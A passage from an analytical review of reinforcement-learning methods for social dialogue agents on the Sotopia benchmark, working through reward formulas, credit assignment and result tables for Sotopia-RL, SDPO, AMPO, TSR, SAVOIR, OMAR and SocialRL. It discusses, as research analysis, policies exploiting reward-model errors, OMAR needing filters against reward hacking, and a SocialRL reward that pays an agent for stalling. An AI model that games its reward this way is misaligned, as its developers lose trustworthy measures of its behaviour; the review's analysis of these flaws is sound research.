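Behaviour cloning also remains competitive. *SocialRL* (2026) compares several agents built on Qwen2.5-7B on all scenarios, with GPT-5.5 as the partner. Its own reinforcement learning method reached a goal score of 7.16, and behaviour cloning came second with 6.87, ahead of Sotopia-RL with 6.49. Sotopia-RL had easily beaten behaviour cloning when Yu and colleagues tested it with the behaviour-cloned model as the partner, so part of its advantage may depend on the partner.

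## Rewarding single utterances on several scores: Sotopia-RL

Sotopia-π selects whole conversations for training, so a rude opening line can be included along with the successful argument. Sotopia-RL, which Yu and colleagues published in 2025, gives each utterance its own reward, so training can make a bad line less likely even if the conversation went well.

That reward uses only three of the seven scores (goal completion, relationship and knowledge), so an agent is penalized for leaking a secret or breaking a rule only if doing so lowers one of those three.

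GPT-4o first plays both characters in 100 of the Sotopia-π scenarios. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, learns to imitate these conversations by behaviour cloning, and GPT-4o labels the utterances in them. A second copy of Qwen2.5-7B learns to predict the labels and serves as the reward model. GRPO then trains the cloned model to score higher on the reward model.

### How GPT-4o labels a line

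GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and rates how much each of one character's lines mattered for a particular score. A line with no impact gets 0, a line with moderate impact gets 1 or 2, and a line with significant impact gets 3. Yu and colleagues turn the rating into a share α between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the judge's score for the whole episode, G:

label = α × G

The shares don't have to add up to 1, so several lines in the same conversation can each receive full credit.

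GPT-4o does this separately for goal completion, relationship and knowledge. The method then rescales each set of labels to run from 0 to 1, as described earlier, and takes the plain average:

reward = (rescaled goal label + rescaled relationship label + rescaled knowledge label) / 3

### One blanket again, with numbers

In a case study by Yu and colleagues, their trained agent plays Naomi, who is camping with Sophia on a cold night with only one blanket. In the same situation, Mia gave up after William refused twice. Naomi acknowledges that the blanket feels good, says she can stay close to the flames, and then suggests, "Let's try sharing the blanket."

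Suppose Sophia agrees, and the judge gives Naomi 8 for her goal, 2 for relationship and 3 for knowledge. GPT-4o rates the proposal 3 for its effect on the goal, 2 for relationship and 1 for knowledge. Dividing by 3 gives shares of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so the labels are 8, 1.33 and 1. Suppose also that the goal labels in the data run from 0 to 10, the relationship labels from −2 to 4 and the knowledge labels from 0 to 8. Then:

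goal: 8 / 10 = 0.800

relationship: (1.33 + 2) / 6 = 0.556

knowledge: 1 / 8 = 0.125

reward: (0.800 + 0.556 + 0.125) / 3 ≈ 0.49

The table adds two more invented lines. One is an idle remark about the stars in the same conversation, which gets a share of 0 on every score. In the other, from a different conversation, Naomi mocks Sophia for feeling the cold. Sophia takes offence and keeps the blanket, and Naomi gets 2 for her goal, −2 for relationship and 0 for knowledge. GPT-4o gives the mockery a full share of the goal and relationship scores.

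| Naomi's line | Goal label | Relationship label | Knowledge label | Reward from goal alone | Reward from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes sharing | 8 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Remarks on the stars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Mocks Sophia | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

When only the goal counts, the mockery gets a higher reward than the harmless remark. Under its instructions, GPT-4o rates how critical a line was, "not the quality of the utterance itself", and the mockery mattered a great deal. Since goal scores are never negative, a line that ruined the conversation still gets a positive label. Under the extra guidelines for the goal score, GPT-4o should rate a line lower if the other character reacted badly to it. This reduces the problem, but the guidelines apply only to that score.

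Relationship scores can be negative, so a damaging line can get a negative label. In the example, this is enough to rank the mockery last. Norm scores would work the same way if the reward included them. A line that leaked a secret in an episode with a secret score of −7 could then get a label of −7.

The case study also shows some confusion about the knowledge score. Yu and colleagues count Naomi's plan to stay near the fire as a sign of knowledge, but Zhou and colleagues defined the score by what a character learns, and Naomi doesn't learn anything by explaining how she'll keep warm. Yu and colleagues' labelling instructions refer to information "gained through the interaction" but don't specify who has to gain it, so a line that informs the other character may also get credit.

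### What the reward model learns

The reward model, R, learns by minimising the squared error:

loss = average of (R(conversation so far, utterance) − reward)²

The best prediction under squared error is the average. Suppose that proposals like Naomi's score 0.5 when the other camper agrees and 0.1 when they refuse, and that both happen equally often in the data. The model's best prediction is then 0.3. It can't predict Sophia's answer, but it can learn from the scores GPT-4o gave in hindsight how well such proposals usually turn out.

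This step took about five hours on four GPUs, and GRPO took about 24 hours on eight. GRPO is available off the shelf, such as in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, so the reward is the part of the method specific to Sotopia.

During GRPO, the policy never holds a conversation. The code that Yu and colleagues released reads the situations from a file of recorded dialogues.

Training without a live partner takes little compute and removes much of the randomness, because variation in a partner's behavior can't affect the comparison among the 16 replies to each situation. However, the recorded situations stay the same while the policy changes. In the tests, the trained agent writes about twice as many words per turn as the cloned model, so by its fifth turn the conversation already contains four of its own long messages. The recorded dialogues contain few such situations, and the reward model was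 also trained on the shorter style.

### Four ways to share out the credit

Yu and colleagues call their rule direct attribution and compare it with three alternatives. Uniform attribution gives every line the full episode score. Singular attribution gives the full score to the most critical line and 0 to the rest. Scaled attribution uses the same importance ratings as direct attribution but makes the labels add up to the episode score.

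Here is how they would divide a goal score of 8 among five lines by Naomi, again with invented ratings:

| Line | Importance | Uniform | Singular | Scaled | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greets Sophia | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions the cold | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Proposes sharing | 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reassures Sophia | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| Says good night | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

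Scaled labels depend on how many other lines mattered. If all five lines had been equally important, each would get 1.6 under scaled attribution and 8 under direct attribution. The reward model's input doesn't include later lines, so it can't predict some of the variation in scaled labels.

Uniform attribution has a better theoretical pedigree than its results suggest. A model that learns to predict the final score from the conversation so far and the next utterance is estimating Q, the expected reward that appears in the formula for the advantage. With unlimited data, that would be a sensible thing to train on. With 100 scenarios, the effect of any single line on the final score is probably too small to find among everything else that affects it. (An appendix to the paper defines uniform labels differently, as the episode score divided by the number of lines, which would also make every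 line in a long conversation look worse.)

The next table gives goal completion for agents trained with each rule, using only the goal score as the reward. The judge is GPT-4o, and the partner is the behaviour-cloned model. The last column comes from Yu and colleagues' separate Best-of-N test, which involved no further policy training. The cloned model wrote several candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one.

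| Attribution | Trained with GRPO, Sotopia-hard | Trained with GRPO, Sotopia-all | Best-of-N, Sotopia-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cloned model) | 6.76 | 7.80 | 6.76 |
| Uniform | 5.61 | 6.76 | 6.79 |
| Singular | 6.64 | 7.72 | 7.07 |
| Scaled | 6.74 | 7.97 | 7.20 |
| Direct | 7.21 | 8.11 | 6.97 |

On the hard scenarios, direct attribution was the only rule that beat the cloned model. The other three matched it or did worse after a day of computing on eight processors. Reinforcement learning on Sotopia evidently doesn't improve a model by default, and whether it helps depends on the labels.

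The ranking changes in the last column, where the reward models only had to choose among ready-made replies. All four did at least as well as using no reward model, and scaled attribution did best. The uniform reward model chose slightly better replies than the cloned model gave by itself, yet training on it lowered the goal score by more than a point. GRPO exploits a reward model's errors much more than choosing among a few replies does, because over thousands of steps the policy can find whatever the model overrates. Direct attribution was more robust to this, which is not the same as being the most accurate.

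### Labels with and without hindsight

In the standard method, GPT-4o reads the whole conversation before labeling each line. Yu and colleagues also had it label each line from the preceding dialogue alone, then trained a reward model and a policy in the same way. The agent trained on these labels scored 6.69 for goal completion on Sotopia-hard, compared with 7.81 for the agent trained with hindsight and 6.76 for the cloned model. Without hindsight, reinforcement learning therefore did not improve on the cloned model's goal completion.

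One plausible reason is that GPT-4o, when it sees only the dialogue so far, can reward only what sounds persuasive to it. The cloned model had already learned to produce such lines by imitating GPT-4o. Hindsight adds information about how the other character reacted. In the phone sale, offering $620 and mentioning that this is slightly above the target price might look friendly and reasonable at the time, but it looks much worse to a reader who knows that the buyer held out for less.

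Scoring utterances in hindsight also has a drawback. A clumsy line gets credit if the partner was generous, and a good one gets little if the partner was never going to agree. The reward model averages over many conversations, which should remove most of this luck unless the partners are all generous in the same way. They may be, since every partner in the data was GPT-4o.

Yu and colleagues conclude that labelling with hindsight matters more than labelling with a strong model. The scores of 7.81 and 6.69 support the first part well. For the second, they show that weaker models gave similar labels to the same lines. An agent trained on the weaker models' labels would therefore probably do about as well, but only a training run would test this directly.

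### One score, three scores or four

The next table compares rewards based on a single score with rewards based on the average of all three. Every agent uses direct attribution, and the partner is again the cloned model. The first four columns show results on Sotopia-hard.

| Reward | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Overall | Goal, Sotopia-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cloned model) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 | 3.16 | 7.80 |
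| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 | 3.49 | 8.11 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 | 3.60 | 8.33 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 | 3.61 | 7.76 |
| All three | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 | 3.80 | 8.57 |

The combined reward gave the highest goal score in both test sets, although the goal had only a third of the weight. It also achieved about 80% of the relationship reward's improvement in relationship and about 80% of the knowledge reward's improvement in knowledge. The secret score fell furthest under the combined reward.

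Rewarding only the relationship produced as much goal success as rewarding the goal, and more when measured on all scenarios. This may be because many Sotopia goals require the other character to agree to something, and a partner trained to imitate GPT-4o's polite style is likely to agree with someone pleasant.

Yu and colleagues write that training on any one of the scores also improved the others. This is true of knowledge, which rose by more than 1.5 points under every reward, perhaps partly because conversations got longer. The agent trained on the goal score alone averaged 19.4 turns, compared with 14.4 for the cloned model. But training on the goal score left the relationship score unchanged on the hard scenarios and raised it by only 0.03 across all scenarios, although training on the relationship score did improve the goal score.

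The choice of scores makes a large difference. Adding believability as a fourth score left goal completion below the cloned model's, so a designer who had started with all four scores might have concluded that multi-dimensional rewards don't work.

Yu and colleagues weighted the three scores equally and point out that a finer search would need many expensive training runs. The single-score rewards are the extremes of such a search, which would also cover mixtures such as half relationship and half goal. Given how well the relationship reward did by itself, the best mixture might give knowledge much less than a third of the weight.

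### Other partners and other agents

With GPT-4o as the partner, the agent trained on all three scores reached 7.17 for goal completion on Sotopia-hard. In the same role, GPT-4o scored 6.97, DeepSeek-V3 6.69 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.64. The same Qwen model trained with four other published methods for dialogue agents scored between 6.76 and 6.87.

The agent leads on goal score only in the hard scenarios. On Sotopia-all, it scored 8.31, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42) and one of the four other methods, EPO, which trains a model to plan its strategy (8.41), though it had the highest overall score in that test (3.90). On the hard scenarios, the adaptive reasoning method of Wang, Li and colleagues reached 7.50. Yu and colleagues leave it out of the comparison because it uses more than 640 tokens (word fragments) per utterance, mostly on thinking, while their own agent answers directly. That distinction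 is fair for anyone concerned about cost, but it matters less for judging which agent is best at reaching its goals.

Sotopia-RL also argues that beating GPT-4o shows that the method goes beyond distillation, the transfer of a stronger model's abilities to a weaker one, because an agent that had only absorbed GPT-4o's skill could at best have equalled it. I'd give this argument less weight.

A student that learns mainly from its teacher's better responses can exceed the teacher's average without having any skill the teacher lacks. The margin is also small. In a separate table, what appears to be the same agent, with the same partner and judge, scores 7.39 instead of 7.17, so a difference of 0.2 may be mostly due to chance differences between conversations.

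That separate table is more useful for comparing rewards because it reports results for the agents with five partners. All the scores are for goal completion on Sotopia-hard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Partner | Cloned model | Trained on goal alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |
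| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |

The agent trained on the goal alone clearly beat the cloned model with only two of the five partners, the cloned model itself and GPT-4o, whose conversations supplied the training data. With the other three, it did about the same or worse. The agent trained on all three scores beat the cloned model with every partner, but with Claude its lead was only 0.17 and its overall score was slightly lower (3.24 against 3.35).

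### Why three scores might beat one

Yu and colleagues suggest that the three scores capture different aspects of a conversation, and that combining them makes the reward model more robust, which keeps the policy from overfitting to it.

Sotopia-RL first tries to rule out the possibility that averaging three labels helps only because the average can take more values than a single label, which might make the rewards easier to learn from. It replaces the 3-point importance scale with a 10-point one and trains again. Goal completion was 6.44 with the finer scale and 6.74 with the coarser one. The 6.74 is identical to the result for scaled attribution, so the test probably used that rule. If so, it shows that finer labels don't fix a method that wasn't working, and it is weaker evidence about direct attribution.

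The results closely fit the idea that the scores are complementary. On the hard scenarios, the goal reward improved goal completion by 0.45 over the cloned model, the relationship reward by 0.48 and the knowledge reward by 0.17. These add up to 1.10, close to the combined reward's gain of 1.05. On all scenarios, the three changes add up to 0.80, and the combined reward gained 0.77. If the three rewards had all taught the same behaviour, the combined gain should have been close to the largest single gain. The match could be a coincidence, since each figure has an error of perhaps 0.1 or 0.2, but it appears in both test sets.

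It is more doubtful that the combined reward model is itself better. In the Best-of-N test, it raised goal completion on the hard scenarios from 6.76 to only 6.85, while the model trained on goal labels reached 6.97. This isn't surprising, because a model that predicts three things at once should be worse at picking the reply that most advances one of them. The combined model's advantage therefore appears only when a policy trains against it for a long time.

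That pattern is what one would expect if the extra scores prevent overfitting. A reply that exploits a flaw in the goal labels gains at most a third of the combined reward, and it has to do tolerably well on the other two scores to beat the competing replies. The results with different partners also support this explanation, as does the training curve, where training on the combined reward converges later than training on the goal reward but keeps the goal score steadier towards the end. This explanation has the most support of those proposed. It also fits the failure with believability, since noisy labels would give the policy something new to overfit.

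Another possibility, which none of these tests excludes, is that part of the advantage of three scores comes simply from teaching the agent to say more. The agent trained on all three scores wrote 76.5 words per turn, against 51.8 for the agent trained on the goal alone and 37.2 for the cloned model. The longer replies do show, as Yu and colleagues argue, that training hasn't reduced the agent to short stock phrases. But a longer turn has room for an argument, a kind remark and a piece of information, as Naomi's does, and each earns credit under a different score. Training on the goal alone with a bonus for length, or on all three scores with a limit of 50 words, would separate the effect of length from the effect of the extra scores. Human raters, who scored a small sample of conversations, also put the agent trained on three scores first, but by only 0.09 points over the agent trained on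 the goal alone.

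## Rewarding segments and whole conversations

Sotopia-RL rewards each utterance separately and relies on GPT-4o, judging in hindsight, to account for the effect of later turns. Six other methods reward a different unit or divide the credit differently. Most have higher reported goal scores, though often with different partners and baselines.

### Pairs of segments

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same context, one better and one worse, without a separate reward model. The loss for a pair is

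loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))])

Here π is a reply's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model drifts from its starting point. The loss falls when the better reply becomes more probable or the worse one less probable.

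A pair of single lines omits how the conversation continued. When whole conversations are paired, training makes a friendly goodbye in a failed sale less probable along with the blunder that lost the sale. SDPO, the method of Kong, Ma and colleagues, compares segments a few turns long. It starts from a failed conversation and a better continuation from the turn where things went wrong, and sums the bracketed expression over a segment of each.

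Suppose each segment has three turns, β is 1, and training has made each better line 1.5 times as probable as before and each worse line 0.8 times as probable. Each turn adds log 1.5 − log 0.8, or about 0.63, for a total of 1.89. Since σ(1.89) is about 0.87, the loss is 0.14, down from 0.69 before training. The two segments have the same number of turns because otherwise the longer one would contribute more terms.

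SDPO credits every line in a segment equally, so a clumsy remark in the better segment still becomes more likely. With GPT-4o as the partner, SDPO raised a behavior-cloned Llama model's goal score from 7.53 to 8.13.

### Choosing how long to think

Wang, Li and colleagues train the agent to choose how much to reason privately before it speaks. Their method, AMPO (adaptive mode policy optimisation), has four modes. In mode 1 the agent answers at once. In mode 2 it considers what the other person wants and which style fits. Mode 3 adds the history, the agent's own goal and a strategy. In mode 4 the agent drafts several strategies and simulates how each would turn out.

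The reward for a reply depends on how far it moves the goal score towards either end of the scale. If the score is s before the reply and s′ after it,

gain = (s′ − s) / (10 − s) if the score rises, or (s′ − s) / s if it falls

reward = (gain + 1) / 2

A reply that raises the score from 4 to 7 has a gain of 0.5 and gets a reward of 0.75. One that lowers it from 4 to 3 gets 0.375. A reply that raises it from 9 to 10 gets the full 1, more than the three-point rise, because it reaches the maximum score. The length factor and the format penalty described earlier then apply.

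Plain GRPO compares replies one by one. AMPO adds an advantage for the mode:

advantage = (reply's reward compared with the group) + (mode's average reward compared with the other modes)

Both comparisons subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. Suppose two replies in mode 1 earn 0.5 each, and two in mode 4 earn 0.8 and 0.6. The reply that earned 0.6 matches the group average, so GRPO would give it an advantage of 0. AMPO gives it an advantage of 1, because mode 4 had a higher average reward than mode 1. With only two modes in a group, this bonus is always 1 for the better mode, even if their averages differ by only 0.01. When all the rewards are equal, the bonus goes to the mode that used fewer words.

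With AMPO, the agent learned to reason more in early turns than in later ones. Mode 4 accounted for 53% of replies in the first four turns, and mode 1 for half of those in turns 14 to 20. With GRPO, the same model chose mode 4 in almost every turn and used 905 tokens per turn, against 647 with AMPO.

In self-play on Sotopia-hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, the goal score rose from 7.14 for the cloned model to 7.44 with GRPO and 7.85 with AMPO. The overall score changed little, from 3.47 to 3.41 with GRPO and 3.54 with AMPO, so the other six scores must have fallen by about 0.7 points in total with GRPO and 0.2 with AMPO. With GPT-4o as the partner, AMPO raised the total of those six scores by about 0.7, so the drop may occur only when an agent talks to a copy of itself.

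The choice of mode matters much more. An agent trained to use only mode 2 scored 0.20 higher on the goal than one trained to use only mode 1, but 0.60 lower overall, so its other six scores must have been about 4.4 points lower in total. The table comparing the modes gives only goal and overall scores, so it doesn't show which of the six were lower. Three human annotators also compared AMPO's conversations with those of other agents and preferred AMPO's on goal completion, relationship and financial benefits. Their comparison didn't cover either of the norm scores.

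### A plan before every line

An August 2026 paper, *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, splits each of the agent's turns into two steps. The agent first reasons and writes a strategy of 20 to 50 words, such as acknowledging a friend's hurt feelings and proposing a trip together. It then writes its response from the strategy, without seeing the reasoning. The paper calls this Think-Strategy-Response (TSR) and trains both steps with GRPO.

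The agent writes eight candidate lines for the best strategy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimates the goal score after each one. If the variance of the eight estimates is above 0.3, each line earns AMPO's goal reward. If it is lower, each line earns up to 5 points for following the strategy. Either reward shrinks if the line repeats phrases from the agent's previous line.

For instance, if six lines lead to an estimate of 5 and two to an estimate of 6, the variance is about 0.19, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the strategy decides. If the estimates are 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 7, the variance is 1.25 and the goal decides. The rule assumes that small differences in the goal estimate are mostly noise. In the paper's test of this assumption, trivial edits to a dialogue, such as an extra space, made the evaluator's scores vary, with variances between 0 and 0.6. Noise alone can therefore push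 the variance above the threshold, in which case the goal decides.

The reward for the strategy is unusual because it includes the norm scores. Claude predicts how the conversation would end and gives 0 to 5 points for the goal. It then subtracts 1 or 2 points for each expected problem with the other six Sotopia scores, including leaked secrets and broken rules. A complete strategy, with both guidance and an objective, earns up to 2 more points. The final advantage is

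advantage of a strategy = 0.4 × (advantage from these points) + 0.6 × (advantage from the goal reward of a line written from it)

In Donovan's case, a plan to confess his leak to Noah might earn 5 for the expected result and lose 2 for the secret, leaving 3, while a plan to praise the comedy might earn 2 and lose nothing. The confession still scores higher, and its lead grows once the goal reward is counted. The line he speaks loses nothing for a leak when the goal decides its reward, although the instructions for judging whether the line follows the strategy mention leaks as a risk.

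With GPT-4o as judge and partner, the method scored 7.65 on goal completion in Sotopia-hard, up from 7.11 for its cloned model. Training only the strategies gave 7.45 and training only the lines of dialogue gave 7.20, so most of the improvement came from the strategies.

Removing the reward for the predicted outcome lowered the goal score by 0.43, the relationship score by 0.44 and the overall score by 0.51. The other five scores therefore fell by about 2.7 points in total. Removing the goal reward for the lines lowered those five scores by about 2.3 points in total, even though that reward contains no deductions for leaks or rule-breaking. Losing the deductions in the outcome reward therefore may not explain most of the 2.7-point fall.

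### What a line makes possible

*SAVOIR* (2026) rewards single lines as Sotopia-RL does but works out their credit by simulation. It removes some of the agent's lines from a finished conversation, together with the partner's replies to them, and lets two models continue from what is left. The value of a set of lines S is

v(S) = average of (0.5 × goal + 0.3 × relationship + 0.2 × knowledge) over the simulated continuations

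A line's credit is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. If lines are added one at a time, starting from none, a line's Shapley value is the average amount by which v rises when that line is added, taken over every possible order.

Take two of Naomi's lines about the blanket, with invented values:

| Lines kept | v |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
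| Mentions the cold | 3.5 |
| Proposes sharing | 6.0 |
| Both | 7.0 |

If the remark about the cold is counted first, it adds 0.5 and the proposal then adds 3.5. If the proposal is counted first, it adds 3.0 and the remark then adds 1.0. The remark's Shapley value is the average of 0.5 and 1.0, or 0.75, and the proposal's is 3.25. They sum to 4.0, the total the two lines add. In the simulations, Naomi can still propose sharing later, so a line gets credit only for what it adds to what she would probably have said anyway.

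The theory guarantees a fair division, but *SAVOIR* then rescales the values within each conversation so that the worst line gets 0 and the best gets 10. Naomi's remark would get 0, although it helped. In the paper's example, a closing remark with a Shapley value of 0.3 also gets 0. The rescaling hides differences between conversations too, because the best line gets 10 whether the conversation went badly or well.

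Trying every set of lines would take too long, so the method samples at most 12n + 2 sets for a conversation with n lines by the agent and simulates two continuations for each. A conversation with eight such lines needs up to 98 sets and 196 continuations. With only two continuations per set, the results are noisy, and the reward model has to average out the noise. Labelling the data and training the reward model took about 20 hours on two graphics processors.

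The *SAVOIR* agent scored 7.18 for goal completion on Sotopia-hard, with GPT-4o as judge and partner. *SAVOIR* reports this as a 7.5% improvement over Sotopia-RL, which scored 6.68 when the *SAVOIR* team ran its official code. Yu and colleagues had measured 7.17 for their Sotopia-RL agent in the same setting, which would leave a difference of only 0.01. In the self-play results for all scenarios, *SAVOIR* lists Sotopia-RL with a goal score of 7.80 and an overall score of 3.55. These match the figures Yu and colleagues report for their cloned model, so the row probably contains the wrong agent's results. Their trained agent scored 8.57 on the goal, above the 8.43 of the *SAVOIR* agent.

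The evidence for the idea itself is better. Simulated continuations alone raised the rerun baseline's score from 6.68 to 6.89, Shapley values alone raised it to 6.96, and the two together raised it to 7.18. Five expert annotators rated the agent's replies as more strategic than Sotopia-RL's, scoring them 4.06 against 3.41 out of 5.

The next table compares the methods evaluated on the same test. GPT-4o is both the judge and the partner, and all the trained agents start from Qwen2.5-7B. The Sotopia-RL figures are the original ones.

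| Agent | Goal, all scenarios | Overall, all scenarios | Goal, hard scenarios | Overall, hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 3.76 | 6.97 | 3.46 |
| Sotopia-RL | 8.31 | 3.90 | 7.17 | 3.61 |
| *SAVOIR* | 8.42 | 3.94 | 7.18 | 3.51 |
| AMPO | 8.60 | 3.94 | 7.50 | 3.65 |
| TSR | 8.78 | 3.96 | 7.65 | 3.71 |

The two agents that reason before speaking score highest. Across all scenarios, TSR beats Sotopia-RL by 0.47 on the goal score and 0.06 overall. The overall score is the average of seven scores, so a 0.47 gain on the goal score alone would raise it by 0.067. That accounts for the whole overall difference, and TSR's other six scores are no better in total than Sotopia-RL's.

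### One reward at the end

All the methods so far update the policy on fixed situations or short segments. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead has the policy generate the whole conversation. In its method, OMAR, one model plays both characters, and the experience of both is used in the same update. GPT-5 reads the finished conversation and gives each character all seven Sotopia scores. The aggregate of these scores is that character's only reward.

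GRPO would not work here. The group would consist of the two characters, and standardising two numbers always gives −1 and 1, whether the scores were 8 and 3 or 8 and 7. Every conversation would become a contest with one winner. OMAR therefore uses PPO, whose critic estimates the expected reward at each point. It divides the credit with a standard formula called generalised advantage estimation:

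δₜ = rₜ + γV(next situation) − V(this situation)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ measures how much better the conversation looks after a turn than before it. The constant γ discounts later rewards, and λ controls how much credit an earlier turn gets for a later improvement.

Suppose the critic predicts a final reward for Naomi of 3 before her first line, 3 before her second and 5 before her third, and her actual reward is 6. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the values of δ are 0, 2 and 1, and the advantages are 2.61, 2.90 and 1. Naomi's second line, the proposal, gets the most credit. Her first line gets nearly as much, although the critic's prediction did not change after it. A smaller λ would reduce that spillover but rely more on the critic's predictions.

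Ordinary PPO would estimate advantages over every token of the conversation, and the estimates become very noisy when hundreds of tokens separate a word from the reward. OMAR first estimates an advantage for each turn. It then treats that advantage as a reward at the end of the turn and estimates advantages for the tokens inside it.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,200 scenarios, with up to five turns per character. They list as a limitation that both characters speak at the same time and read each other's words afterwards. Training also needed filters against reward hacking to produce useful results.

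Jiang and colleagues tested the trained agent in 100 conversations with the untrained Qwen model, again using GPT-5 as the judge. They tested the Sotopia-RL agent against the same model. They show the results as a chart and describe the gains on the Sotopia scores as moderate but consistent. The gains were larger on five scores that training had not used, such as empathy and willingness to compromise.

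One of the paper's examples of good behaviour is a character who wants fried chicken tonight and promises his health-conscious friend a salad bar tomorrow. The offer is sensible, but he gives up nothing by making it, because the episode ends before tomorrow and nobody checks whether he keeps his word.

The chart leaves out the secret and financial scores because all the models scored near zero on both "with no meaningful variation". But if two characters in 100 gave away everything and lost 10 points each, the average secret score would still be −0.2, which is hard to see next to goal scores of 7 or 8. The method is the only one here that puts the original secret score into the reward at full range, and the published results can't show whether that made the agent more discreet.

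### A reward at every turn of a whole conversation

*SocialRL* (2026) also uses PPO over complete conversations but adds a reward after every line:

reward at a turn = 0.3 × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆p₆), plus 1 × (final success) at the last turn

The six values of p are process scores for progress towards the goal, choice of tactics, attention to the other person's feelings, consistency with the character, coherence with the conversation, and the quality of the line as a single turn. None covers secrets or rules. For each score, Qwen3.5-35B writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria suited to that point in the conversation, and p is the share of them that the line passes.

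The weights w sum to 1 and change with the stage of the conversation. Early lines should build rapport, middle lines should advance the goal, and late lines should close the conversation without harming the relationship. The same model judges the stage and proposes the weights within fixed limits.

In the paper's main example, Ethan has to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. The trained agent says, "Let's set a quick timer for your next turn". Suppose this line passes half the criteria for progress, two thirds of those for turn quality, and all the other criteria. With the hand-set weights that the paper uses for comparison, its reward would be 0.90 early in the conversation and 0.82 late, because the weight on progress rises from 10% to 30%.

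The untrained model, playing Ethan, let Benjamin come up with a time limit and merely agreed to it. The judge gave it 0 for the goal because Ethan had not brought about the solution, and gave the trained agent 1. The relationship improved by the same amount in both conversations.

Process rewards can add up to more than the reward for final success. If an agent averages 0.8 on the process scores, each line earns 0.24. With the paper's discount of 0.95 per turn, the total reward is about 1.75 if the agent succeeds on the fourth line and about 2.56 if it succeeds on the tenth. An agent that can succeed early therefore gets more reward by delaying. The criteria for turn quality include not stalling, but a stalling line would have to fail many criteria before delay reduced the total reward.

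The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the agents talked to four partner models, ranging from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5.5. Three annotators rated 100 conversations, and their average ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.93 for goal, 0.95 for relationship and 0.82 for process.

With GPT-5.5 as the partner, the trained Qwen2.5-7B agent reached its goal in 63.3% of conversations on a test set built from the Sotopia-π scenarios, up from 52.5% before training. Without process rewards, the figure was 53.2%, so rewarding only the final result led to little improvement. With fixed weights, it was 58.7% to 60.9%.

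Replacing PPO with a version of GRPO that also covered whole conversations gave 53.4%. That version compares every turn with one average for the group, so a good reply to a partner who has already refused looks worse than an ordinary reply to a partner who is about to agree. PPO avoids this problem because its critic estimates a value for each situation separately. Sotopia-RL avoids it because all 16 replies in each group respond to the same situation.

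Training did not always raise goal scores. On Sotopia-hard with GPT-5.5 as the partner, the Qwen2.5 agent's score rose from 4.18 to 5.54 and a Llama agent's stayed about level, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma-3-4B's from 7.05 to 6.22. The paper's headline gain of 9.2 percentage points is an average over all partners, models and test sets, and much of it comes from conversations with weaker partners.

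### The earlier methods under one protocol

*SocialRL* also retrained SDPO and Sotopia-RL on Qwen2.5-7B with the same data and tested everything the same way. Its Sotopia-π test has 259 unseen scenarios. The judge gives 1 for the goal only if it finds a clear commitment in the dialogue, and it rates the change in the relationship from −1 to 1 (multiplied by 100 in the table). The figures are averages over the four partners.

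| Agent (Qwen2.5-7B) | Goal reached (%) | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.3 | 31.1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 47.4 | 29.2 |
| SDPO | 43.9 | 31.0 |
| Sotopia-RL | 48.6 | 26.0 |
| SocialRL | 52.3 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.5, for reference | 69.0 | 38.8 |

Sotopia-RL beats behaviour cloning by 1.2 points on the goal, or about three scenarios out of 259. It does slightly better than cloning with three of the partners and slightly worse with Qwen3.5-35B. Its relationship score is 3.2 points lower than cloning's and 5.1 points lower than the untrained model's, although relationship is one of the three scores in its reward.

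That last result doesn't hold in the other tests. On all 90 original scenarios, Sotopia-RL's relationship score was 2.18, against 2.09 for behaviour cloning and 1.99 for the untrained model. On the hard scenarios, Sotopia-RL beat cloning on both the relationship score (1.79 to 1.67) and the goal score (5.09 to 4.68). Reinforcement learning on single lines probably adds a little to behaviour cloning, but much less than the original test with a cloned partner suggested.

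SDPO scored lower than behaviour cloning on the goal dimension in all three Sotopia tests. Kong and colleagues had clearly improved a behaviour-cloned model with SDPO, so either the retraining differed in some important way or the method doesn't carry over to this model and these partners.

The comparison favours SocialRL in one respect, because it was trained for the strict success that the test measures, while Sotopia-RL's reward comes from GPT-4o's scores on the original scales. An agent that wins a partial concession, such as half the blanket, may score well on a scale from 0 to 10 but get 0 on the strict test. SocialRL is also ahead on the original scales, at 5.99 against 5.09 on the hard scenarios, so its advantage is probably real, though for some partners it is smaller relative to cloning than the strict test implies.

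### Which scores count and which appear in the results

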